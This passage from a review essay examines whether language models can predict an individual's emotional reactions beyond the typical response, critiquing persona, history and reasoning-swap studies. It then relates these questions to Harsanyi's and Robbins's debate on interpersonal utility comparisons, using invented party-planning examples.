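Even in Zhou and colleagues' results, the gains are modest. Profiles cut the Wasserstein distance by 11% for Qwen2.5-7B and 4% for Llama 3.3-70B, and changed it by less than 1% for the other two models. For the two smaller models, predictions improved by a statistically significant amount on about a third of the appraisals. One of these was whether the writer accepted the consequences, on which crowd-enVENT's readers hardly agreed.

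A bigger problem is that neither test measures whether a reader's own profile helps predict that reader's answers, since shuffling the profiles among the readers of one event wouldn't change the score. A gain could mean only that varied prompts produce more varied answers. The readers were also judging somebody else's experience, so these results can't show whether a profile of the person who had the experience helps predict what that person felt.

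### Whether a profile only narrows the stereotype

A model given a person's profile may only be predicting the typical reaction of a smaller group instead of the typical reaction of people in general. If told that an anxious 70-year-old woman has lost her job, for example, it might make the same prediction for every woman who fits that description.

A profile can improve the prediction by narrowing it to the typical reaction of a particular group, but only if the groups really differ and the model has accurate information about how they differ. *Persona-E²* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) discusses a failure that other researchers have named "personality illusion", in which a model imitates the stereotyped behaviour of a personality instead of appraising events as people with that personality do.

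Thirty-six people filled in personality questionnaires and then read 3,111 short texts from news, social media and personal stories. For each text, they chose one of six emotions or "neutral" to describe how it made them feel. These data suit the question well because they are self-reports from people who all read the same texts, although they concern reading about an event rather than living through it.

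Yang and colleagues sorted the readers into six groups with similar Big Five scores and found that readers agreed more with members of their own group than with people outside it. Agreement was 61% within a group of three and 35% with outsiders, compared with 49% and 41% for a group of eleven. They take this as evidence that personality influences disagreement about emotions.

Group size could explain much of it. From the smallest group to the largest, the gaps were 26, 20, 18, 14, 14 and 8 percentage points. If agreement means choosing the group's most common emotion, random groups would also show such a pattern, because each member's answer has more effect on which emotion is most common in a small group. For example, if personality had no effect, every reader might have a 50% chance of choosing sadness, 30% anger and 20% fear. In random groups of three, with ties broken at random, an average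 of 66% of members would then choose their group's most common emotion, compared with 40% of outsiders, which is also a gap of 26 points. To show an effect of personality, the groups would have to agree more than random groups of the same size.

Yang and colleagues report that language models had difficulty predicting how people's reactions differed, especially to social media posts. Adding personality information helped, and Big Five scores reduced stereotyped answers more than Myers–Briggs types, which sort people into sixteen categories. Researchers could test whether the models were still relying on a narrower stereotype by swapping the profiles of two readers with similar traits but different reactions.

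### A test with both controls

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) examines how well language models predict individuals' answers in surveys and experiments, using both a typical-answer baseline and swapped profiles. The questions weren't specifically about emotions, but predicting a person's answer to a question has the same structure as predicting their emotional reaction to a situation.

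The main comparison of profiles covers 133 questions and 1,728 participants. Each score is the squared correlation between participants' answers and GPT-4.1's predictions, after the average answer to each question is subtracted from both. The last column shows these scores converted back into correlations.

| Profile given to GPT-4.1 | Squared correlation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 0.03 |
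| Demographics | 2.19% | 0.15 |
| Full record of earlier surveys | 4.44% | 0.21 |
| Full record, predictions reassigned to other people | at most 0.036% | at most 0.02 |

The full record included psychological measures, cognitive tasks and economic preferences, and the model clearly used information from it that was specific to the person. However, demographics alone gave about half the benefit, so part of the full record's benefit may have come from knowledge about groups rather than the individual. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues studied, the other participants' average answer was a more accurate prediction than the language model's, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on scales from 0 to 100.

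Careless answers are not the main reason the correlations are small. In one dataset, people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. Noise made up 38.8% of the variance in their departures from the average, 6.4% came from some people giving generally higher answers than others, and 54.8% was specific to the person and the question. The model recovered about a third of the general differences but only a tenth of the specific ones. Participants' earlier answers recovered 58% of the specific differences, so these were stable enough to predict from the right information.

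A general profile may not contain that information. The model captured 13.4% of the variance on questions about which policies people supported, compared with 0.4% on the other questions. But it also seems to have left some useful information unused. A simple statistical formula that used the same records, and had learned from other participants' answers to each question, captured 15.4% of the variance on this dataset, compared with the model's 5.3%.

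If emotions follow the same pattern, knowing that someone is high in neuroticism would help predict that they are often anxious, but would help less in predicting whether speeches or funerals make them more anxious. In Lakey's example, the most important information about Person 2 was their unusual calm at funerals, which a Big Five score wouldn't show.

Training GPT-4.1 on people's answers didn't improve its predictions of individuals either. The spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the spread among people, but the share of variance it recovered in how a particular person answered a particular question fell from 4.3% to 1.7%.

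### Interviews

A long interview might contain details that a questionnaire leaves out. According to Ahn and colleagues, Park's team built simulated participants from the self-reports of about 1,000 people, including two-hour interviews. The simulated participants reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

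Knowledge of typical answers alone could produce a figure similar to the 85% from Park's team. As an invented example, suppose people repeat 80% of their own answers after two weeks, and the most common answer to each question matches 65% of their answers. A simulation that gave everyone the most common answer would then be 65/80, or 81%, as accurate as the people themselves. Ahn and colleagues note that Park's team compared people's answers rather than their departures from the average, so the 85% doesn't measure how much the interviews added.

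*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) uses 555 interviews in which people talked about recent emotional and social experiences. But the models had to predict people's scores on a short Big Five questionnaire, rather than their feelings about particular events. Even a perfect prediction of someone's neuroticism would not show how they reacted to a particular argument or illness. A more direct test would be to withhold some of a person's emotion ratings, predict them from the rest of the interview, and then repeat the predictions with a different person's interview.

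### The person's earlier reports

The service workers' entries from SemEval-2026 come closer to that test. Hryhoryeva and colleagues had a model predict a worker's feelings from a new entry. They gave it either earlier entries by the same worker, with their ratings, or random entries by other workers. The table shows results for GPT-OSS 120B on the development data. The correlations are the competition's combined scores, and the errors are in levels of the rating grid.

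| Examples in the prompt | Valence correlation | Valence error | Arousal correlation | Arousal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 from the same person | 0.617 | 0.655 | 0.380 | 0.431 |
| 15 from the same person | 0.647 | 0.590 | 0.370 | 0.420 |
| 20 from the same person | 0.661 | 0.568 | 0.378 | 0.433 |
| 15 from other people | 0.629 | 0.685 | 0.351 | 0.417 |
| 15 from other people, different prompt | 0.657 | 0.701 | 0.374 | 0.411 |

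With 15 examples in matching formats, the person's own history raised the valence correlation only from 0.629 to 0.647. A different prompt without history reached 0.657. Changing the format affected the correlation about as much as adding the history did. When the researchers separated essays from lists of feeling words, the correlation fell to 0.616 with history and rose to 0.647 without it.

The history had a clearer effect on the size of the errors. It lowered the valence error by 14%, from 0.685 to 0.590, but didn't lower the arousal error.

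The comparison is only roughly a swap test, because the prompts differed in more than whose examples they contained. The researchers chose the other people's examples so that every label appeared about equally often, which shows the model how the whole grid works, while a person's own history may contain only two or three labels. Only the prompts with the person's own history told the model to follow that writer's personal way of expressing emotions.

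The worker who chose the middle level of valence for a cheerful list of words had given the same answer every time. With this worker's history, the model predicted the ratings of all four entries exactly. Without it, the model predicted the highest valence for three of them. The history corrected a large error, but the model may have learned only to repeat the worker's answer.

A history can contain several kinds of information about a person:

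- **Scale use.** The person may avoid the ends of the grid or read one of its labels in an unusual way.
- **Vocabulary.** "Okay" may mean that one writer is content and another is miserable.
- **Temperament.** The person may generally feel better or worse than others do.
- **Reactions to particular situations.** The person may dread busy shifts that most colleagues enjoy.

Only the last of these is a person-by-situation effect. Temperament is hard to distinguish from scale use, because a cheerful person and someone who likes high numbers can give identical ratings. Learning that a person's ratings run high or low would reduce a model's errors without raising its within-person correlation. The SemEval results look somewhat like this, but the researchers report combined correlations for these prompts, so we can't see the within-person effect.

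*Less Is Personal* (2026) uses a stricter control, though it is about tailoring language models to individual users rather than predicting emotions. Besides swapping whole profiles, it replaces single records with other users' records that have similar content and are about equally relevant to the task. For the workers, this would mean replacing an entry about a tiring but friendly shift with a colleague's similar entry. If the predictions stayed equally accurate, the original entry would have been useful as an example of the task and not as evidence about its writer.

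Hryhoryeva and colleagues also tried replacing older examples in the history with the model's latest predictions. This raised the valence error from 0.590 to 0.635, perhaps because early mistakes became examples for later predictions.

### The person's own reasoning about the event

CAREBench shows a similar contrast between evidence from the person and text generated by the model. Sun and colleagues added the writers' own explanations of their five appraisals to the story and asked the models to predict the appraisal ratings again. In another condition, they added explanations that the models had generated when responding as if they were the writer. The table gives the errors on a scale from 0 to 1.

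| Model | Story only | With the writer's reasoning | With the model's own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.357 | 0.338 | 0.374 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.365 | 0.343 | 0.376 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 0.430 | 0.394 | 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.395 | 0.343 | 0.362 |
| PsyLLM | 0.349 | 0.347 | 0.371 |
| EmoLlama | 0.443 | 0.434 | 0.444 |

All six models predicted more accurately when they were given the writer's reasoning. With it, Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, was more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 given only the story. This suggests that better evidence about the person can improve predictions more than using a stronger model.

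In tests on the four open models, explanations of responsibility, control and certainty most improved the ratings of those same qualities. Explanations of whether the event mattered, and whether it helped or hurt, made less difference. This fits the view that the stories left out information about control and responsibility.

The task is much easier when the model is given the writer's reasoning. One writer, who had bet on a basketball team and watched it lose, explained that they hadn't felt in control "because I was just watching the game from home". The model then had to predict how much the writer agreed that the situation was under their control, which it hardly needed to infer. Surprisingly, the error fell by only 5% for Claude and 13% for Llama. The five explanations didn't cover everything in the 22 statements, and some of the remaining error must be noise in the ratings.

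The explanations helped less with predicting emotion words. For individual accounts, F1 changed by no more than 0.03 in either direction, although scores calculated across all accounts improved for most models. According to Sun and colleagues, models recognised more of the emotions writers had reported but also added some they had not. Giving the models the writers' numerical appraisal ratings worked better for predicting the strength of positive feelings, where Claude's error fell from 0.213 to 0.166.

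The models' own reasoning raised the appraisal error in every model except Llama and lowered F1 for negative emotion words in all six, with GPT-5.2's F1 falling from 0.630 to 0.527. Sun and colleagues found that the models often exaggerated the emotion. In the basketball example, Claude wrote that losing money on the bet had left it feeling "completely powerless and frustrated". The writer had mentioned frustration but had explained the lack of control matter-of-factly. A model that reads its own exaggerated account before choosing a rating may treat the exaggeration as further evidence.

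A model's generated reasoning can't add facts about the person because it comes from the same story. It could still help the model use details it would otherwise overlook, as may have happened with Llama. For the other models, it seems mostly to have added errors.

### Swapping the writer's reasoning for an observer's

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the models follow the reasoning they receive. For each appraisal, they selected accounts in which the writer's rating and an observer's rating were on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. They gave the models each story with the writer's reasoning, then with the observer's reasoning instead, and recorded how the predictions changed.

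In an invented example, a cyclist crashes and rates their own responsibility 5, while an observer rates it 2. The cyclist's reasoning mentions going too fast, and the observer's mentions ice on the road. A model predicts 4 from the first text and 3 from the second. Its prediction has changed by −1, and the human rating by −3. The researchers calculated such pairs of changes for many accounts and correlated them:

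*correlation between (prediction with observer's reasoning − prediction with writer's reasoning) and (observer's rating − writer's rating)*

The correlations were moderate to strong for most appraisals with Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen. They were weaker with Llama and PsyLLM, and close to zero with EmoLlama. For most models, the predicted strength of feelings also changed in the expected direction, most clearly when the writer and observer disagreed about whether the event had helped or hurt.

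A model that predicted only the typical reaction to the event would fail this test, because the story stays the same and its prediction wouldn't change. The test therefore shows that the better models can change their predictions for the same event when given different accounts of how somebody saw it. A model needs this ability for distinctive accuracy whenever the person's view of the event is unusual.

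The correlations are less informative about the accuracy of the predictions. A model whose predictions always moved a tenth as far as the ratings would still get a correlation of 1. The selection of accounts also makes high correlations easier to reach. Ratings on opposite sides of the midpoint differ by at least two points, so the calculation excludes smaller disagreements, which are probably harder to predict.

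The test also doesn't show that a model can work out the person's reasoning without being given it. A model succeeds by following the observer's reasoning, even when the observer has misunderstood the writer and the prediction therefore moves away from what the writer reported. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure doesn't prove that a model reasons causally from appraisals to emotions.

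The test distinguishes models that look similar in ordinary accuracy. Llama and PsyLLM predicted negative emotions reasonably well from the stories, but they responded less to the swap than Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen did. They may have relied more on learned associations between types of events and feelings, which work well for writers who react as most people do.

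## From predicted feelings to an individual's utility

Someone planning an evening for friends, or deciding which of several people most needs help, has to estimate how good each outcome would be for each person. Economists and philosophers call a numerical measure of this the person's utility. A predicted feeling is evidence about utility, but inferring utility from it requires several assumptions.

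### What each step assumes

In an invented example, Gus writes about a colleague's party, and a model predicts that he felt uncomfortable there. Someone concludes that the party was bad for Gus and that it harmed him more than it benefited his friend Farah. The table breaks this conclusion into steps.

| Step | Conclusion | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| From the account to the feeling | Gus felt uncomfortable | The model knows how Gus reacts to parties, and not only how most guests do |
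| From the feeling to his goals | He had wanted a quiet evening | No other desire or belief explains the discomfort equally well |
| From his goals to his utility | The party was worse for him than staying at home | Quiet matters more to him than anything the party offered |
| From his utility to a comparison | He lost more than Farah gained | One unit of utility means the same for both of them |

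Whether the party was bad for Gus also depends on what utility means. It can mean felt wellbeing, which is how good an outcome makes him feel, or strength of preference, which is how much he wants that outcome. Nineteenth-century utilitarians used the first meaning. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, prefers the second, because people often care about something other than their own feelings. Somebody who gives a friend a present mainly wants the friend to be pleased, and somebody working on a problem may want to solve it more than they want the pleasure of success.

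If the party was for his sister's birthday, Gus might have preferred to be there even if he felt uncomfortable all evening. A model that predicted his valence rating perfectly would be right about his felt wellbeing that evening but could still be wrong about whether he preferred to be there.

Feelings also depend on what a person expected. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, describe their experiments in which participants judged how somebody felt after a gamble. The judgements depended on the amount won and how it compared with the gamble's average payout. Falling short of that average affected the judgements more than exceeding it. Participants also thought people would feel worse after narrowly missing a bigger prize.

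Suppose two people each win $50, one from a gamble that pays $20 on average and the other from one that pays $80. The first will probably feel better, so an observer who treated feelings as a measure of the outcome would conclude that $50 was worth more to that person. These experiments measured what observers expect gamblers to feel rather than what gamblers report, but Ong and colleagues note that the pattern fits well-known theories of how people value their own gains and losses.

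### Working back from an emotion to a desire

Observers often infer what people want from how they react. If someone opens a present and looks surprised and happy, an observer will probably conclude that they wanted it and didn't expect it. Researchers call this reverse appraisal, and Ong and colleagues write it as an application of Bayes's rule:

*P(beliefs and desires | emotion, outcome) ∝ P(emotion | beliefs, desires, outcome) × P(beliefs and desires)*

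The first term on the right is how likely the emotion would be if the person had those beliefs and desires. The second is how likely those beliefs and desires were before the observer saw the emotion.

The review describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a character puts white powder in a colleague's coffee, the colleague lives or dies, and the character shows an emotion such as surprise. Participants judged whether the character thought the powder was sugar or poison, and whether the character wanted to harm the colleague. A model based on Bayes's rule closely matched the participants' answers.

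The following numbers are invented. A host cancels a party to which 100 people were coming, of whom 80 had wanted to go.

| | Disappointed | Relieved | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had wanted to go | 56 | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| Had not wanted to go | 2 | 12 | 6 | 20 |

If Gus looks relieved, the probability that he hadn't wanted to go rises from 20% to 12/16, or 75%. The host learns something about Gus from his reaction that couldn't be learned from the typical guest's wishes.

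But suppose nobody saw how Gus took the news, and a model predicts that he was disappointed because most guests were. If we treat this prediction as an observation, the same table gives a probability of 56/58, or 97%, that he had wanted to go, up from 80%, even though we have learned nothing new about Gus. We can avoid this mistake by averaging the estimates for all three reactions, weighted by the probability of each, which gives 80% again. A predicted emotion can improve an estimate of what somebody wants only if the prediction used evidence about that person, such as their own account.

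An observer can also start from what somebody did. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) models how people predict the emotions of contestants in a British game show. Two players secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

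The researchers' model first uses a player's choice to infer their preferences, including how much they want money, mind getting more or less than the other player, and care what the audience will think of them. The model then calculates how well the result satisfied those preferences, how it compared with what the player expected, and what would have happened if either player had chosen differently. It uses these quantities to predict the strength of 20 emotions, such as joy, guilt and envy.

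A simplified calculation with invented weights shows why the preferences matter. Let a player's utility be the money won, in thousands of dollars, minus a fairness weight times the amount by which they beat the other player. Two players each steal $100,000 from an opponent who split. For the first, with a fairness weight of 0.1, stealing is worth 100 − 10 = 90, and the win is a delight. For the second, with a weight of 0.8, it is worth 100 − 80 = 20, less than the 50 that splitting would have brought, so this player has reason to feel guilty.

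Preferences for money alone could not explain human observers' predictions. The observers took social preferences into account for nearly every emotion, and a little information about an individual player changed both their predictions and the model's. The model therefore offers a worked-out method for using evidence about a person to make predictions specific to that person. But Houlihan and colleagues compared the model with observers and deliberately did not test whether either was right about what players felt.

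Ong and colleagues give two reasons why observers may be wrong. An observer may consider different features of an event from those that matter to the person, for instance when applying their own culture's ideas about emotions to someone from another culture. The observer may also be mistaken about what the person believes or wants. Ong and colleagues give the example of Bob, who won't predict Sally's surprise at a glowing performance review if he wrongly thinks she had already heard about it.

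### Language models that infer goals and needs

Zhu, Chong and colleagues (2024), in *Reading Users' Minds from What They Say*, asked language models to infer people's goals directly, without predicting their emotions. Twenty-four people each wrote a comment about a product they had bought or meant to buy. They then described what they wanted to do with it, the practical steps this involved, and the broader aspirations behind it. They also rated from 1 to 5 how strongly these goals related to each of 13 psychological needs, including autonomy, security and competence.

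GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and twenty designers read comments and tried to give the same answers as the users. A separate program turned the written goals into lists of numbers. The researchers then scored the answers by cosine similarity, which compares two lists of numbers by the angle between them and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. GPT-4 matched the designers at inferring goals and needs, and did better on some of the goals.

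One user, who had written about a portable phone charger, wanted to stay connected and to feel safe knowing they could contact someone. GPT-4 answered that the user wanted to be always connected and reachable, organised and efficient. This scored 0.586, and one designer's answer scored 0.571. But most people who carry a charger presumably want to stay connected, so GPT-4 could have given a similar answer without inferring anything about this user.

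The study doesn't report how well a description of the typical user would have scored. Even a fixed answer could do well on the needs. The researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, so the similarity between two sets of ratings can't be negative. If an invented user gave three needs a 5, three a 4, three a 3, two a 2 and two a 1, a system that answered 3 for every need would have a similarity of 0.85 with that user.

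Neither the designers nor GPT-4 made significantly more accurate inferences from longer comments. Zhu and colleagues suggest that observers may get much of what they need from prior knowledge, or that even the longest comments contained little extra information. If prior knowledge is the main reason, GPT-4's accuracy was probably largely normative, but the study's results don't show which explanation is right.

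### What it is worth to know the individual

Even an accurate prediction about an individual is useful only if it changes what somebody does. In another invented example, a host chooses between a party and a quiet dinner for Emil, Farah and Gus. For now, the numbers are utilities on a common scale.

| | Emil | Farah | Gus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 4 | 4 | −4 | 4 |
| Quiet dinner | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
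| Whichever is better for each | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |

A host who knows only the averages will choose the party for everyone, for a total of 4. A host who knows each person's preferences, and can arrange both events, will send Gus to the dinner and the others to the party, for a total of 9. The benefit per person is

*value of personal information = mean of each person's best option − mean of the option that is best on average*

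Here it is 9/3 − 4/3, or 5/3 per person. No information about these three people could improve the choice by more than that, so gathering it would not be worthwhile if doing so reduced utility by more.

The value can be zero even when people react very differently. If the party were worth 9 to Emil, 5 to Farah and 2 to Gus, it would still be better than the dinner for all three. A model could predict these differences perfectly, and so have excellent distinctive accuracy, without improving the host's decision.

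Imperfect personal predictions can also do harm. Sending Gus to the dinner gains 5, but wrongly sending Emil or Farah there loses 3. Suppose the host follows a model that assigns Gus to the dinner 60% of the time and wrongly assigns each of the others there 20% of the time. The expected gain over a party for everyone is 0.6 × 5 − 2 × 0.2 × 3 = 1.8, or 0.6 per person, about a third of the maximum. If the model instead assigns each of the three to the dinner 40% of the time, regardless of what they like, the expected change is 0.4 × 5 − 2 × 0.4 × 3 = −0.4, so the host would do better to ignore the model and hold the party for everyone.

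### Harsanyi: imagining oneself with another's tastes

Adding up the three people's numbers makes sense only if a 4 represents the same amount of utility for Emil as for Gus. People make such comparisons all the time. Harsanyi (2008), *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the example of someone who can't use a ticket to a Mozart concert and wonders which friend would enjoy it most.

According to Harsanyi, people judge another person's utility by imagining themselves in that person's position, with that person's tastes, education, social background, values and psychological make-up. They then ask what they would prefer and how much satisfaction they would get from it. This relies on the similarity postulate, the assumption that two people's basic reactions are much the same after allowing for all the known differences between them. Someone who hates seafood would misapply the postulate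 if they used their own disgust to judge how much a fish lover would enjoy a seafood dinner.

He also gives the idea a mathematical form:

*utility of person i in situation A = V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ)*

*Aᵢ* stands for the person's resources and circumstances in that situation. *Rᵢ* stands for the characteristics, resulting from genes, education and experience, that make this person's preferences differ from other people's. *V* represents the psychological laws that determine utility from *Aᵢ* and *Rᵢ*, and is the same for everyone.

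A model that predicts only the typical reaction leaves out *Rᵢ*. It avoids the seafood hater's mistake of using one's own tastes, but it uses the average person's instead, so it will misjudge anyone who hates fish in a population that mostly likes it. Harsanyi's postulate doesn't justify this, because it lets observers assume that people are similar only after allowing for their differences.

A persona prompt fills in a few items of *Rᵢ*, and a person's own explanation of how they saw an event can supply more important ones. Harsanyi thought that people could estimate someone's utility reasonably well if they knew enough about that person and tried hard to imagine being them, but could be quite wrong if they knew little. He expected it to be hardest with people from a very different cultural and social background. He thought comparisons between people were still meaningful despite such errors,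 and we often have to make them anyway. For example, a parent with too little food has to divide it even when unsure whose hunger is worse.

*Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* raises another objection, which is that a person may have characteristics an observer couldn't acquire without becoming somebody else, so the observer can't fully imagine being that person. For instance, it is hard to say what *you* would prefer if you had been born to different parents in another century. The paper proposes replacing empathy with sympathy, so that observers care about the person instead of imagining being them, and it allows sympathetic observers to disagree. That may solve the problem of identity, but a sympathetic observer still has to find out what the person likes and dislikes, such as Gus's dislike of parties.

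### Robbins: no way to test the comparison

The economist Lionel Robbins (1932), in *Significance of Economic Science*, accepts that people compare one another's satisfactions in daily life, but denies that any evidence could show who is right. He is criticising the argument that redistributing income from the rich to the poor raises total satisfaction because each extra pound matters less to a person the more they have. Robbins replies that the premise is about one person with more or less money, while the conclusion compares different people.

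He contrasts two disagreements. If two observers disagree about whether A prefers one thing to another, they can ask A, or offer A the choice and watch. But if they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from an income of £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking won't help, because A and B may each claim to be the more satisfied, and neither can observe the other's mind. A blood test wouldn't measure their satisfaction either.

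Robbins concludes that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction is a convention. He writes that if somebody claimed that members of their caste got ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as members of a lower caste, we could be indignant but could not prove them wrong. In his view, convenience or moral principles could justify the convention, but science could not.

Harsanyi agrees that the similarity postulate cannot be tested directly. He answers that scientists also need untestable principles, such as a preference for simpler theories, because many theories always fit the same facts. If two people behave the same way, or we have allowed for the differences in their behaviour, it would be arbitrary to suppose that their feelings differ in some hidden way. He adds that we use the same reasoning to conclude that other people have feelings at all. So it would be illogical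 to accept that others enjoy a good dinner but reject the assumption that they enjoy it about as much as we do, after allowing for taste, health and bodily needs.

This is a good reason to treat people's capacities as equal when there is no evidence of a difference. But the comparison with other minds is weaker than Harsanyi suggests, because people who all enjoy dinner could easily differ in how much they enjoy it. He admits, for example, that if a group claims to greatly enjoy an esoteric form of abstract art that he doesn't enjoy, he may have no way to tell whether they really do or are deceiving themselves.

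The practical stakes may be smaller than the argument suggests. Robbins himself called the practical implications "very slender" in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (reprinted in 1997), his comment on a paper by the economist Roy Harrod.

### Perfect predictions on unmatched scales

Robbins's contrast also applies to predictions by language models. Researchers can check whether a model correctly predicts that Gus prefers dinner to a party, because Gus can tell them. They can't use his ratings to check whether his dislike of the party is as strong as Emil's enjoyment of it. The two may use the scale differently, as Ana and Ben did, and a person's rating might be related to their utility as follows:

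*rating = a + b × utility*

Here *a* is how high that person's ratings generally are, and *b* is how far they spread them out.

Now suppose the numbers for the party and the dinner are ratings, and a model predicts all six exactly. If everyone uses the scale the same way, the party has the higher total utility, 4 against 3. But if Gus halves his numbers because he avoids strong answers, his utilities are really −8 for the party and 2 for the dinner. The party's total is then 0 and the dinner's is 4, so the host should choose the dinner for everyone. The model's error is zero in both cases, so the host can't tell from its predictions which one is true.

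Each person's best option stays the same if Gus halves his numbers, and Gus still prefers the dinner. A host who can arrange both events therefore needs to know only each person's order of preference, which Robbins accepted as testable. A host who must choose one event for everyone also has to compare units of utility between people. So does a host who wants to know whether the value of personal information is 5/3 or, if Gus halves his numbers, 2.

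The necessary comparison also depends on the moral theory. Harsanyi points out that a utilitarian, who maximises the total, has to compare gains and losses but not absolute levels. If we add 10 to both of Gus's numbers, both totals rise by 10 and the party is still ahead by 1. The philosopher John Rawls gives priority to the worst-off person, and applying his rule to utility requires comparing levels. With the original numbers, the rule favours the dinner, because the worst-off person gets 1 there and −4 at the party. After we add 10 to Gus's numbers, the rule favours the party, where the worst-off person gets 4.

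Economists can calibrate one person's scale by offering them gambles. If Gus would be equally happy with a quiet dinner or a coin toss between the party and a concert, then the dinner lies halfway between the other two on his scale. In one of Harsanyi's examples, a man pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, so winning the prize must matter to him at least a thousand times as much as losing the $5. Rawls and other critics have objected that such choices show only a person's attitude to gambling. Harsanyi replies that people's readiness to take risks reflects how much they want something. For example, someone might risk their life to escape a government that has barred them from university.

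Even if he is right, a person's choice in a gamble only shows how much one thing matters to them relative to another. The refugee's choice shows that education was very important to them relative to their own safety. To conclude that they wanted education more than somebody else did, we have to assume that safety matters about equally to both people.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends comparing utility between people with an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, the just perceivable increment of happiness. If the smallest increase a person can notice counts equally for everyone, it could serve as a common unit. But people who notice finer differences would have more units between misery and joy, so their feelings would count for more. More accurate emotion predictions could not settle whether they should.

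### When typical predictions are good enough

Tak and Gratch argue that an average observer's view may suit many applications as long as nothing is known about the individual and no model can reliably account for how individuals vary. They think this view offers some objectivity and standardisation, whereas self-reports reflect personal biases and contexts. It may also raise fewer privacy concerns, because nobody has to reveal what they felt.

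The party example partly supports them. If the host knows that one guest in three dislikes parties but not which one, and can't ask, a party for everyone gives the highest expected total. Sometimes everyone has to have the same thing, such as the music in a waiting room. Collecting personal information also takes time and money and intrudes on people's privacy, and the information may not be worth it.

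But the average doesn't show how the losses are divided among the guests. The party has the higher total, yet Gus is 5 worse off than he would have been at the dinner, while Emil and Farah lose nothing. Suppose the host makes the same choice on 30 evenings. If the three guests took turns being the one who disliked the party, each would lose 50 over the 30 evenings. If it is always Gus, he loses 150 and the others lose nothing. The total loss and the model's average accuracy are the same in both cases. Tak and Gratch acknowledge this kind of risk, warning that the average view could over-generalise, reduce diversity and inclusion, and perpetuate biases in how people see one another.

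This objection is strongest when the same people repeatedly have unusual reactions, when the losses are serious and when people can't easily refuse what others choose for them. A bad film recommendation does little harm, since the viewer can turn the film off. But a care home that planned every resident's day around typical reactions could make life worse for the same few residents for years, especially if they found it hard to complain.

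Often the host doesn't need a better prediction, because offering both events and letting the guests choose also gives a total of 9. This works without comparing people or having a theory of their emotions, but the guests must know what they would like, feel free to say so, and not spoil the party for one another by staying away. When people can't choose for themselves, someone has to predict for them, and may have little more than the typical reaction to go on. Whoever does this can still check whether the person's behaviour fits the prediction, and change the plan if, for example, Gus keeps leaving early.
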